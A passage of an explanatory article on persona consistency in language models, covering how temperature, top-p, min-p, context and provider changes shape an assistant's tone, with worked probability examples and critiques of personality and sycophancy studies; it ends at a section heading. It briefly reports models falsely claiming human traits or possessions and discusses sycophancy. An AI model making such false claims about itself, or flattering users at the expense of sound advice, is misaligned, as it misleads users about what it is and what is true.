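# Persona Consistency in Deployed Language Models: How Tone Changes with Sampling Temperature and Context

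## Persona, tone and the ways they can change

Persona consistency is the degree to which a language model keeps the same character and manner across replies, conversations and users. A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models trained to continue text in the voice of a helpful assistant. Their makers choose that voice with some care, but the same assistant can still be chatty with one person and stiff with another, or begin a long conversation politely and end it brusquely. Some of these changes are faults, but a sensible designer would want others. Telling them apart requires a rough idea of how a model produces a reply.

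### How a model produces a reply

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step its input is the context, which is all the text so far, including the conversation, any files or tool results, and any instructions the company running the model has placed at the top. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling routine then draws one token according to those probabilities, under settings such as temperature that make unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn. The token goes at the end of the context, and the step repeats until the reply is finished.

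The probability of a complete reply is therefore a product:

P(reply | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × P(token 3 | context, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next, so a chance choice early in a reply can influence everything after it. A reply to "How are you?" that begins with "Ha" will probably continue in a different tone from one that begins with "I".

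A habit that is rare in any one sentence can also show up in many replies. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of putting a joke into any given sentence when no joke has come before. About a third of its twenty-sentence replies will then contain at least one joke, since 1 − 0.98^20 is roughly 0.33. Once a joke is in the context, another becomes more likely, so the same model answering the same question will write some replies that are jokey throughout and most with no jokes at all.

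### Where the default persona comes from

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting text well requires some model of people. To continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, a program has to track what each of them knows and wants. According to the paper, a model at this stage can simulate a vast range of characters, none of which is "the" model.

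One can get a language model to act as an assistant simply by writing the input as a dialogue between a human and an "Assistant" and letting the model continue the Assistant's side. In 2021, Askell and colleagues did this by placing fourteen sample conversations, in which the Assistant behaved helpfully, before the user's request. The model itself doesn't change. Marks and colleagues describe the method as conditioning in the probability-theory sense, because helpful continuations become likely given the opening text.

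Post-training goes further by adjusting the model's internal parameters. Developers train the model on many such dialogues so that the replies they prefer become more probable and the ones they dislike become less so. When the model is in use, much of its personality can also come from the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or the company running the model places before the conversation. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and better at adapting its tone to context, in a change titled "Personality System Prompt Update".

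Training produces a default persona, the one a model shows when nobody has asked it to play another. This persona comes from the model's parameters, not from a stored script or a list of approved phrases. In contexts resembling those of its training, the model usually gives a warm continuation, for example, more probability than a cold one. It can still produce other characters. Anthropic's document on the character it wants Claude to have describes Claude as one of many characters that the underlying network can compute. Post-training may tie a model to its default persona only loosely, as *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes about three openly available models.

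Anthropic concedes that even the people shaping the Assistant do not fully know who it is, because its personality depends on countless associations in the training text that they do not control. One result is that models sometimes write as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Presumably neither company trained for such details. Marks and colleagues, who collect these cases, attribute them to the human characters in the training text, which the model draws on when it fills in what the Assistant would say.

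That explanation is plausible, but a few striking anecdotes cannot establish it, and its proponents are unsure how complete it is. They leave open whether a model might have something like aims of its own behind the character. The answer matters little for the study of tone, because the way a model generates text makes its persona a matter of probabilities in either case.

### Style, self-description and conduct

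Persona means the character a model presents through its attitudes, its manner and how it describes itself, and it shows only over many replies. Tone is narrower, covering just the manner of a reply as distinct from its content. A reply's tone might be warm, curt, formal or joking, and it can be recognised from that reply alone.

Studies of whether personas hold sometimes measure different things, so it helps to distinguish style, self-description and conduct. Style includes length, formality, warmth and emoji use. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* gives an example from November 2026. Its writer asked "How are you?" in two modes of ChatGPT. Work mode replied with a polite sentence or two, while Chat mode added a smiley, a remark about Mondays in the world of AI and a question in return.

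Self-description is what a model claims about itself, for instance that it has preferences, feelings or physical possessions. The small talk just quoted is awkward here. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asked that the assistant not pretend to be human or to have feelings, but also that it respond naturally to pleasantries. A researcher counting claims to feelings might score "I'm good, thanks!" as a lapse, while one rating friendliness would score it as a success.

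Conduct is what the model agrees to do, including whether it refuses a harmful request, corrects a false statement or gives way when a user insists. A model can become much more casual with no change in its conduct, or keep a professional style while agreeing to something it should have refused. So a finding that "the persona drifted" means little unless we know whether the researchers scored tone or conduct.

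A model's tone can also change together with its accuracy. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated the model behind free ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers. In the company's own tests, as reported in Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the one released three weeks earlier on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI adjusts that score for length, so shorter answers covering fewer points probably don't fully explain the drop. On a test of mental-health situations the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's score was about as uncertain, the gap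 is a little over two standard errors of the difference, which is only suggestive evidence of a real decline. These results don't prove that cutting the flattery caused the errors, since one update can include many changes, but they do show that an update announced as a change of tone may also affect accuracy.

### Four kinds of change

Imagine a garden-supply shop that puts a chat model on its website, with a system prompt asking for brief, friendly help.

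Run-to-run variation means differences between replies to the same input with the same model and settings. For example, two customers might each open a chat by asking, in the same words, whether they can return an opened bag of fertiliser. One gets a cheerful paragraph with an exclamation mark, and the other gets two flat sentences.

Another customer spends an afternoon planning an allotment with the assistant, and by the sixtieth message its replies have become long and confiding. This is persona drift, an unrequested change in persona or tone that builds up or appears as context accumulates. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) defines it slightly more narrowly, as a gradual move away from the personality the provider specified.

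A third customer writes "yo my tomatoes r dead lol" and the model replies in slang. This is a persona switch, a change from one persona or tone to another triggered by an identifiable cue. If the message is reworded without slang, the model replies in its usual tone.

One Tuesday, every customer gets replies that are half as long and have no greeting. The shop has changed nothing, but the company that supplies the model released a new version overnight. A change made by the provider is strictly speaking a switch too, with the update as its cue, but it deserves separate treatment because customers cannot find the cause in their conversations or undo the change by rewording their messages.

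The formula for the probability of a reply clarifies these distinctions. In run-to-run variation, the probabilities and the context stay the same and only the draw differs. In drift, the context differs because it has built up, and in the slang case it differs because it contains one particular cue. When a provider retrains the model, the probabilities change even for an identical context. When a provider rewrites the system prompt, as OpenAI did in January 2026, the model can stay the same, but the context changes in a part that users do not normally see.

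Any of these could produce a single curt reply. To find out whether a rude answer was an unlucky draw or whether rudeness has become likely, the shop's owner would have to sample repeatedly from the same context.

There is some evidence that random sampling changes a model's persona only within limits. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate each other for twenty turns on controversial topics, and represented each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Each model tended to end up in its own region. When they repeated selected debates with three different random seeds, the runs took different paths but finished in comparable regions. Three seeds is a small sample, and two models debating public policy is very different from a conversation with a customer. Still, the result is what one would expect if a persona is a stable tendency with noise around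 it. They also found that models differ in how much a partner influences them. When they paired different models, GPT-4.1 nano readily took on its partner's traits, while Claude Haiku mostly shifted its partners towards its own.

### Which changes are faults

Consistency of tone cannot be the aim in itself, because an assistant does its job better when it adapts its tone to the user's situation. A person who writes that their father died this morning and asks how to cancel his phone contract should get a gentler answer than someone who wants the syntax of a spreadsheet formula.

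Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that a model's tone may change with context. Anthropic wants Claude to be more playful in casual conversation and more precise in technical discussion while its character and values stay the same, much as a person speaks differently to different people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) allows context alone to change the defaults for tone and style, but the defaults for truthfulness and objectivity may change only when someone explicitly asks, and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

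A very small cue should sometimes change a model's manner completely. In one example in the 2025 Model Spec, a developer asks for an HTML form "with no markdown formatting". The right reply is the bare code, because a program will probably consume it, and a friendly "Sure!" at the top could break something. OpenAI explains that without those four words, the right reply would include text around the code.

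Adapting tone goes wrong when the model misreads the user's cues. Early in 2026, ChatGPT often used a soothing tone that would have suited someone in distress, telling people to "take a breath" when they had only asked for information. Users complained that it treated them as though they were panicking, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*. OpenAI toned the habit down in March.

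None of the four kinds of change is always good or always bad. Run-to-run variation is harmless when it affects only the wording, and welcome when someone wants ten ideas for a name. It is a fault if the model tells one customer that the fertiliser is returnable and the next that it is not. Drift is the most suspect because, by definition, nobody asked for it, but a conversation that grows less formal over an afternoon need not be a problem unless the model's self-description or conduct has changed too. A switch is justified when the cue is a good reason for the new manner. Changes by the provider are usually deliberate but can still be unwelcome. One user in the TechRadar report complained of losing "every bit of personality I worked hard to craft" when OpenAI merged the Chat and Work modes in a trial.

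The hardest cases are those where it is unclear what counts as manner. In its revision of 29 October 2026, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from the Model Spec, reasoning that how a model responds should follow each user's language, culture and preferences. It kept objectivity as a firm requirement. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a user may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it expects the user would like to hear. In the company's example, reported in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have described themselves as committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they have asked for a partisan reading.

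The deleted passages included sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reasonably objects that these were never matters of style. Warmth is hard to classify. ChatGPT users can adjust it in a personalisation menu, next to emoji use, whereas Anthropic's document includes warmth and care for people in the character that Claude should keep across all its interactions. A reply that turns cool halfway through a conversation could therefore be a legitimate adjustment of style by OpenAI's standard and a lapse of character by Anthropic's, unless one separates warm phrasing from actual concern for the user's interests, which is hard to do from a transcript.

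These documents also describe targets that models may not meet. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the October revision. An observer can use a published standard to judge whether a given change is a bug, but needs experiments to measure how often the change happens. Designing a useful experiment requires first deciding which features of the persona should stay fixed while the manner adapts.

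## What sampling settings do and who controls them

A model can answer the same question curtly one time and cheerfully the next because a sampling routine draws each token at random. A few numbers, called sampling settings, control that draw. They affect only the choice among tokens the model has already scored, not the model's parameters. For several years, any developer building on a commercial model could choose these settings, and developers commonly lowered the temperature when an assistant was erratic. During 2025 and 2026, the largest providers withdrew most of that choice, and their models now mostly sample at values the provider has fixed.

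### How temperature changes the odds

The raw score that a model gives each token is called a logit. The sampling routine turns logits into probabilities with a formula known as the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. Exponentials are positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1, the formula gives the model's unaltered probabilities.

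Suppose the garden shop's assistant is about to greet a customer and has only three possible openings, each a single token. The warm one has a logit of 3, the neutral one 2 and the flippant one 0.

| Opening | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 3 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Neutral | 2 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Flippant | 0 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Out of a thousand customers, about 2 would get the flippant opening at T = 0.5, 35 at T = 1 and 122 at T = 2.

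At a given temperature, token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_a − z_b) / T), so the warm opening is about 20 times as likely as the flippant one at T = 1. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to about 400, and doubling the temperature reduces it to its square root, about 4.5.

Temperature never changes the ranking of possible next tokens, so a low setting favours whichever tone is already most likely, which may not be the tone anyone wants. If a customer's jokes had made a flippant opening the most likely one, lowering the temperature would produce more flippant replies.

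### Why high temperatures can break text

With three sensible options, a high temperature adds variety and does little harm. But a real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and at most steps nearly all of them would be nonsense.

The danger is easier to see with an equivalent way of applying temperature, which is to raise each token's original probability to the power 1/T and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If one token has probability 0.99 and 10,000 others have 0.000001 each, the others have a combined share of 1% at T = 1. At T = 1.5, the likely token's weight is 0.99^(2/3), or about 0.993, and each of the others has a weight of 0.000001^(2/3), or 0.0001. The 10,000 small weights add up to 1, so after rescaling, those tokens have a combined share of about 50%.

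So the model would write an absurd token at half of all such steps. The share is about 9% at T = 1.2 and 91% at T = 2, which is why text can go from slightly odd to unreadable over a fairly small range of temperatures. The text also gets worse as the reply goes on, because each absurd token becomes part of the context the model continues from.

The example is artificial, since real tails are not flat and most steps are less lopsided. But it shows that high temperature can make unusual but plausible tones more common, and can also lead the model to sample tokens that don't fit any tone.

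### Greedy decoding, top-k, top-p and min-p

The simplest way to avoid sampling an unlikely token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero in the sampling formula, so software generally treats it as a request for greedy decoding. This method can still miss the most probable reply. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.4 as the first token. The best continuation has probability 0.3 after "Sure" and 0.9 after "Yes". Greedy decoding takes "Sure" and produces a reply with probability 0.18, although the best reply starting with "Yes" has probability 0.36.

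Other methods still draw at random but limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 40, only 39 of the 10,000 nonsense tokens remain, and at T = 1.5 their combined probability is about 0.4%. Because k is fixed, top-k can also discard good tokens. If a hundred first names would suit the hero of a story equally well, a limit of 40 excludes sixty of them.

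Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens it keeps varies with how the probabilities are spread. Google gives the example of tokens A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If top-p is 0.5, the model can choose A or B but never C. In the long-tail example, a top-p of 0.95 keeps only the likely token, because its probability of 0.99 already exceeds 0.95. Raising the temperature then has no effect, because the model has no other token to choose.

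How well top-p protects against nonsense tokens depends on whether it is applied before or after temperature. Google describes applying top-k first, then top-p, then temperature, which gives complete protection here. Some open-source programs apply temperature first. With the same settings, at T = 1.5, this lowers the likely token's probability to about 0.50 before top-p is applied, so top-p keeps around 9,000 nonsense tokens to reach 0.95 and gives almost no protection.

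Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, it excludes the nonsense tokens at any temperature below about 6, even if the program applies temperature first.

These limits can also affect tone. In the shop example, the warm and neutral openings have a combined probability of 0.965 at T = 1, so a top-p of 0.95 removes the flippant opening. A lower temperature would only make it rarer. The assistant may still turn flippant later in the reply if a joking token is among the likely ones at some step.

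### Early choices and small risks

The first few tokens affect tone more than most later ones, because a flippant opening makes later flippant tokens more likely. Suppose each of the twenty sentences after a flippant opening has a 30% chance of containing a joke, and each sentence after any other opening has a 1% chance. Flippant replies will average six jokes and the rest 0.2. If the average over all replies at T = 1 is about 0.4, a reader who sees only that average can't tell that a few replies contain about six.

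A setting that slightly changes the odds at one early step can change the tone of whole replies. Small risks at later steps also add up. If each token has a 0.1% chance of breaking the intended tone, the chance of at least one break in a 300-token reply is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%.

Temperature changes this figure greatly. If each step is a choice between one off-tone token with probability 0.001 and one acceptable token with probability 0.999, then at T = 0.5 the risk per token falls to about one in a million, and the risk for the whole reply falls to 0.03%. At T = 1.5, the risk per token rises to about 1%, and the reply has a 95% chance of at least one break.

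Those calculations assume that every token carries the same independent risk, which is roughly true at best. The tone can easily change at the start of a sentence, but almost never in the middle of a long word. Off-tone tokens also cluster, since one joke makes another more likely. Suppose a researcher counts tokens across many replies and finds that 0.1% are off-tone. That is an average of 0.3 per reply, but if they come in runs of ten, only about 3% of replies contain any. The 26% figure is right only if 0.1% is the risk for each token when every earlier token in the reply was on-tone.

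The risk may also be concentrated in certain conversations. If a tenth of customers' questions carry a 1% risk of a break per token and the rest carry none, the average risk per token is still 0.1%, but about 9.5% of replies will have a break. Finding out how many replies have a break therefore requires counting them in whole replies from a real model, not just calculating from per-token risk.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies

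Greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same input, even though it involves no random draw. Anthropic tells developers that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. Google's cloud service lets developers fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, but according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the service makes only a best effort to repeat the response.

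Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token, usually at much lower precision.

Rounding makes results vary only when the order of addition changes. This can happen on a busy server, which processes many users' requests together in batches, because the size of the batch can determine how the hardware splits up its sums. A customer's logits can therefore differ in the last few digits depending on how many other people are using the service. This usually doesn't affect the reply, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one has the higher logit. After that, two replies to the same prompt have different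 contexts and may continue differently.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent an open-weight Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 replies were the same. The fix made the model slower, which is a drawback for a company serving millions of people.

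Changing "Queens" to "New York City" doesn't affect tone, but if a warm and a neutral opening were nearly tied, switching between them would change the tone from the first word. Temperature 0 removes most variation between runs, but a single greedy reply still doesn't reliably show what a model will always say.

### Who sets the values now

People who use chat apps have rarely had access to these settings. Developers could choose them in the requests their programs sent to a model through the provider's interface, or API. Each of the three largest American providers has now restricted that choice in a slightly different way.

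Anthropic first restricted sampling settings with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which accepts a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to the company. Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, and later Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which covers Anthropic's newest models, tells developers to leave out all three.

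*Claude Fable 5*, a page from Amazon Web Services, gives the limits for a related model released in June 2026. Temperature must be 1.0 and top-p must be at least 0.99 but below 1, though either can be left unset. Top-k is unavailable. A developer can therefore remove at most the least likely 1% of the probability. In the example above, that would have removed the 10,000 nonsense tokens but kept the flippant opening, which had a probability of about 4%.

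Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended a temperature of 1.0 for all Gemini 3 models but let developers change it. Less than a year later, on 21 July 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k, and released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ignore all three. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists the defaults as a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. The change also applies to all later Gemini models, and Google plans for future generations to return an error if developers set these parameters.

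Gemini 4 Argon followed on 13 October. EvoLink, a reseller, lists an error for temperature or top-p values outside the model's valid range, which suggests that values within the range are still accepted, though they may have no effect.

OpenAI ties the restriction to reasoning, the steps many recent models write out before their visible reply. According to a user's table of models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, posted in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings. GPT-5.2 was an exception when a developer set its reasoning effort to "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise requires developers to remove temperature and top-p unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

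OpenAI also tells developers to remove the options that return the probabilities of individual tokens when reasoning is on. Without these probabilities, researchers can't read the odds of a warm opening from a single request and have to estimate them by collecting many replies and counting the warm openings.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models | Error for non-default values | Anthropic |
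| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ignored | Google |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Must be removed | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Must be removed unless effort is "none" | OpenAI, or the developer at "none" |
| Open-weight models | Available | Whoever runs the model |

Developers can more easily miss a setting that is ignored than one that causes an error. As the software developer Schmalbach points out in a blog post about the Gemini change, requests with ignored settings still go through, but the application no longer has the controls it relied on.

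The service that carries a request to a model can also affect which sampling settings apply. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, drops these settings for Claude Opus 4.7, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it confirms that requests with these settings still succeed. A researcher who used OpenRouter to compare Sonnet 5 at temperatures 0 and 1 would be comparing two samples taken at the same setting, and might well conclude that temperature has no effect on the model's personality.

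A setting can even stop working without any change to the developer's program. On 8 October 2026, Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. One developer had reported that the older model's temperature could still be adjusted through the API. If so, any application that set the temperature lost that setting that day.

Open-weight models are the main exception, because anyone can download their parameters and run the sampling routine themselves. Whoever runs the model can set temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p, or write a new sampling rule. Google publishes such models, including the Gemma 4 family released in April 2026. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others may still limit the settings it offers.

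### Reasoning effort, verbosity and prompts

In place of sampling settings, providers now offer control over how much a model reasons before it answers. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced Google's version, the thinking level. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs effort. The levels have similar names but are not standard units. Google describes its levels as relative allowances, not guaranteed numbers of tokens, and the model may still think even at the lowest level, "minimal". Anthropic changed the token allocation behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so "medium" differs between the two models.

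Default effort levels also differ between models. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash default to medium, and Claude Fable 5.2 defaults to high. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* gives medium as the default for Opus 5.5. A developer who moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without specifying an effort level will get more reasoning as well as a different model. If the assistant then sounds different, either change might be the cause.

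Both of those Claude models always think, and a request to turn thinking off returns an error. Anthropic found that on Fable 5.2, a prompt instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop the model from thinking at medium effort or above. Opus 5 lets developers disable thinking at effort levels up to high, but doing so does not restore the temperature setting, as it does on OpenAI's models.

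None of the three companies presents effort as a control for tone. Anthropic describes it as a way to trade capability against speed and cost. Effort could still affect tone indirectly, because the model's reasoning, which may run to a page or be absent, becomes part of the context for its reply. OpenAI and Anthropic now let developers change the effort partway through a conversation, so the tone could change for a reason the user cannot see.

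The effort setting is also a poor way to control length. On Claude Opus 5, lowering it reduces thinking but doesn't reliably shorten the visible reply, and Anthropic advises developers to ask for conciseness or a target length instead.

A verbosity setting can do different things on different platforms. OpenAI introduced one with GPT-5 in 2025, with low, medium and high values for the length of the visible answer. OpenRouter's verbosity setting for Claude Opus 4.7 sets Anthropic's effort level instead, so a developer who chose low verbosity there to get short replies would mainly get a model that thinks less.

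Developers therefore control style mainly through written instructions. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed, heavily formatted answers and may repeat certain phrases across sessions. It provides sample instructions that ask for plain paragraphs and ban stock expressions such as "delve" and "it's worth noting". Anthropic also recommends prompting as the way to guide its models. Google suggests that developers who want more predictable output write explicit rules into the system instruction, its name for a system prompt. Such rules can make replies more alike, but the model still draws each token at random.

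Developers have also lost prefilling, which was well suited to controlling tone. Anthropic and Google used to let developers write the first words of the model's reply, and the model would continue from there. The shop could have started every reply with "Happy to help!" to prevent a flippant opening. Claude Opus 4.7 and later return an error for prefilled replies, as do Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

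### Why the settings went, and what developers lost

Google explains its advice by saying that earlier models often benefited from adjusting the temperature, but Gemini 3's reasoning works best at the default of 1.0. It says lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

Models get stuck in loops because, once a model has repeated a passage a few times, the context makes another repetition likely. Suppose that at T = 1 the model has a 90% chance of repeating the passage and a 10% chance of moving on. It will escape after about ten rounds on average. At T = 0.5, the chance of moving on falls to about 1.2%, and escape takes about 82 rounds on average. With greedy decoding, the model may never escape. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning has many opportunities to get stuck.

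High temperatures would also be a problem for long reasoning. If we again roughly assume that steps are independent, a 0.01% risk of a damaging token at each step becomes a 39% risk over 5,000 tokens. It may also matter that developers train reasoning models on text sampled at particular settings. A fixed temperature is therefore defensible for hard reasoning tasks. That reasoning applies less to a shop assistant that writes three friendly sentences, and Google's guide includes no figures for how much performance drops or at what temperature.

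The developers who object haven't produced figures either. In the forum thread *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, one argues that the longer the context, the lower temperature and top-p need to be, and that Gemini 3.5 Flash is unsuitable for long chats without those controls. This is one person's experience, but it describes a use for the settings that would not show up in a mathematics exam.

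Another complaint is about repeatability. The thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* objects that Anthropic made the change on a single day with no transition period, and asks what to do about applications that used temperature 0 to get nearly deterministic output. Anthropic is right that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical replies, but it can still make them much more repeatable. In the Thinking Machines experiment, 1,000 long replies at temperature 0 came in only 80 versions, whereas temperature 1 would very probably have produced close to a thousand. That repeatability is very useful to someone checking whether an edit to a system prompt has changed an assistant's tone.

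Prompting can replace some of what temperature did. In the shop example, an instruction that widened the gap between the warm and flippant logits from 3 to 6 would reduce flippant openings about as much as halving the temperature. An instruction can also be more selective, discouraging jokes with customers while leaving the model free to vary its advice about tomatoes. But while the formula gives the exact effect of temperature on a given set of logits, nobody can calculate in advance how far a sentence in a system prompt will move them. The shop's owner has to test the instruction and count the flippant openings.

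## What happens to tone and personality when temperature is varied

Raising the temperature could change a persona in two ways. It could shift the average, making the model's typical reply warmer, ruder or more anxious. It could also widen the spread, so that individual replies stray further from the same typical reply. The difference would matter to the garden shop's owner, because a shift would in effect give the shop a different assistant, while a wider spread would make the same assistant less predictable.

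Researchers have used personality questionnaires, moral questions and long pieces of prose to test whether changing the temperature widens the spread of a model's responses or shifts their average. Up to a temperature of about 1, the spread usually widens and the average barely moves. The main studies that report a shift in the average also tested much higher temperatures, at which some models stop answering properly.

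### How noise can look like a change of personality

A wider spread of answers can shift the average on its own, which makes some results hard to interpret. Suppose two models rate how talkative they are from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire. At a temperature of 1, model A answers 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and model B gives the same answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The table gives each model's average answer and its standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average.

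| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, average | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Model A, standard deviation | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Model B, average | 4.76 | 4.50 | 4.28 |
| Model B, standard deviation | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Both models' answers become more variable, but only model B seems to become less talkative. Its answers were already at 5, the top of the scale, so more variation can only lower its average. At an extremely high temperature, any model would pick all five numbers equally often and average 3 on every trait. A researcher who looked only at averages could mistake this noise for a change in personality.

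Temperature affects tone in the same way. In the shop example, doubling the temperature made the average greeting more flippant, although the warm opening was still the most likely.

### Two reports of a shift

Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, built a test of sycophancy, the habit of pleasing a user at the expense of sound advice. Each item contains a user's message and two ready-made replies, one principled and one sycophantic, and the model must answer "A" or "B" to pick the one with the stronger reasoning. In an appendix, they ran 75 items on three models at three temperatures. They conclude that tone drifts at moderate temperatures and that the structure of the output collapses at high ones. Their accuracy figures correspond to these numbers of errors out of 75:

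| Model | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 6 | 61 |

The evidence for tonal drift is the number of errors of each type, such as hedging or preferring a politer reply. Between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 each made one more hedging error, and nothing changed for Mixtral. One extra error per model can't establish drift. GPT-4o had made five errors on the same items in the main experiment, at a temperature of 0.1, so differences of this size look like noise. The models also labelled their own errors, which adds more variation. They answered only in single letters, so their own tone couldn't be measured.

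The collapse is real for Gemma 2. Random guessing would get about half the items right, so 61 errors must mean that the model mostly failed to give a usable letter, and Pandey and colleagues describe its output as incoherent. They write that GPT-4o also fell well below 50% accuracy, but their table shows 81%. Ordinary sampling noise could explain much of that smaller drop. If a model picks the right answer with probability 0.9 at a temperature of 1, doubling the temperature lowers that to 0.75. Pandey and colleagues credit Mixtral's stability partly to instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), but the other two models had it too.

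Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, report a more definite shift. They gave the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-statement personality questionnaire, to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low mood, fell as the temperature rose (correlation −0.59), while extraversion increased (correlation 0.50). Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness showed no significant relationship with temperature.

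Each model answered each statement once per temperature, which makes 7,560 answers in all. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou pooled the six models, however, and probably calculated each correlation from only 21 points, one per temperature. If they had treated each model at each temperature as a separate point, they would have had 126 points, and the correlation of −0.19 that they found for agreeableness would have been significant at the usual 5% level. They report that it wasn't, which suggests that they used one pooled score per temperature.

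With 21 points, the p-values are about 0.005 for neuroticism and 0.02 for extraversion. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if temperature had no effect. But testing five traits makes it more likely that at least one correlation will look significant by chance, and the paper mentions no correction for that. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 1%, and only the neuroticism correlation is significant at that level.

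Even the neuroticism result doesn't show how far the score moved, because a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, and that line can be nearly flat. Pooling six models also smooths out their individual noise, which can produce a high correlation from a small change. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou note that answers were relatively stable up to a temperature of about 0.5 and unstable above it, so the higher temperatures may account for most of the trend. Random answering would pull both traits towards 3. If neuroticism started above 3 and extraversion below it, this could explain the results, and the correlations alone can't rule it out.

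Each model was prompted to answer the questionnaire "as if you were a human taking a personality test", so the answers may describe the human it simulated rather than its default persona.

### Questionnaires at ordinary settings

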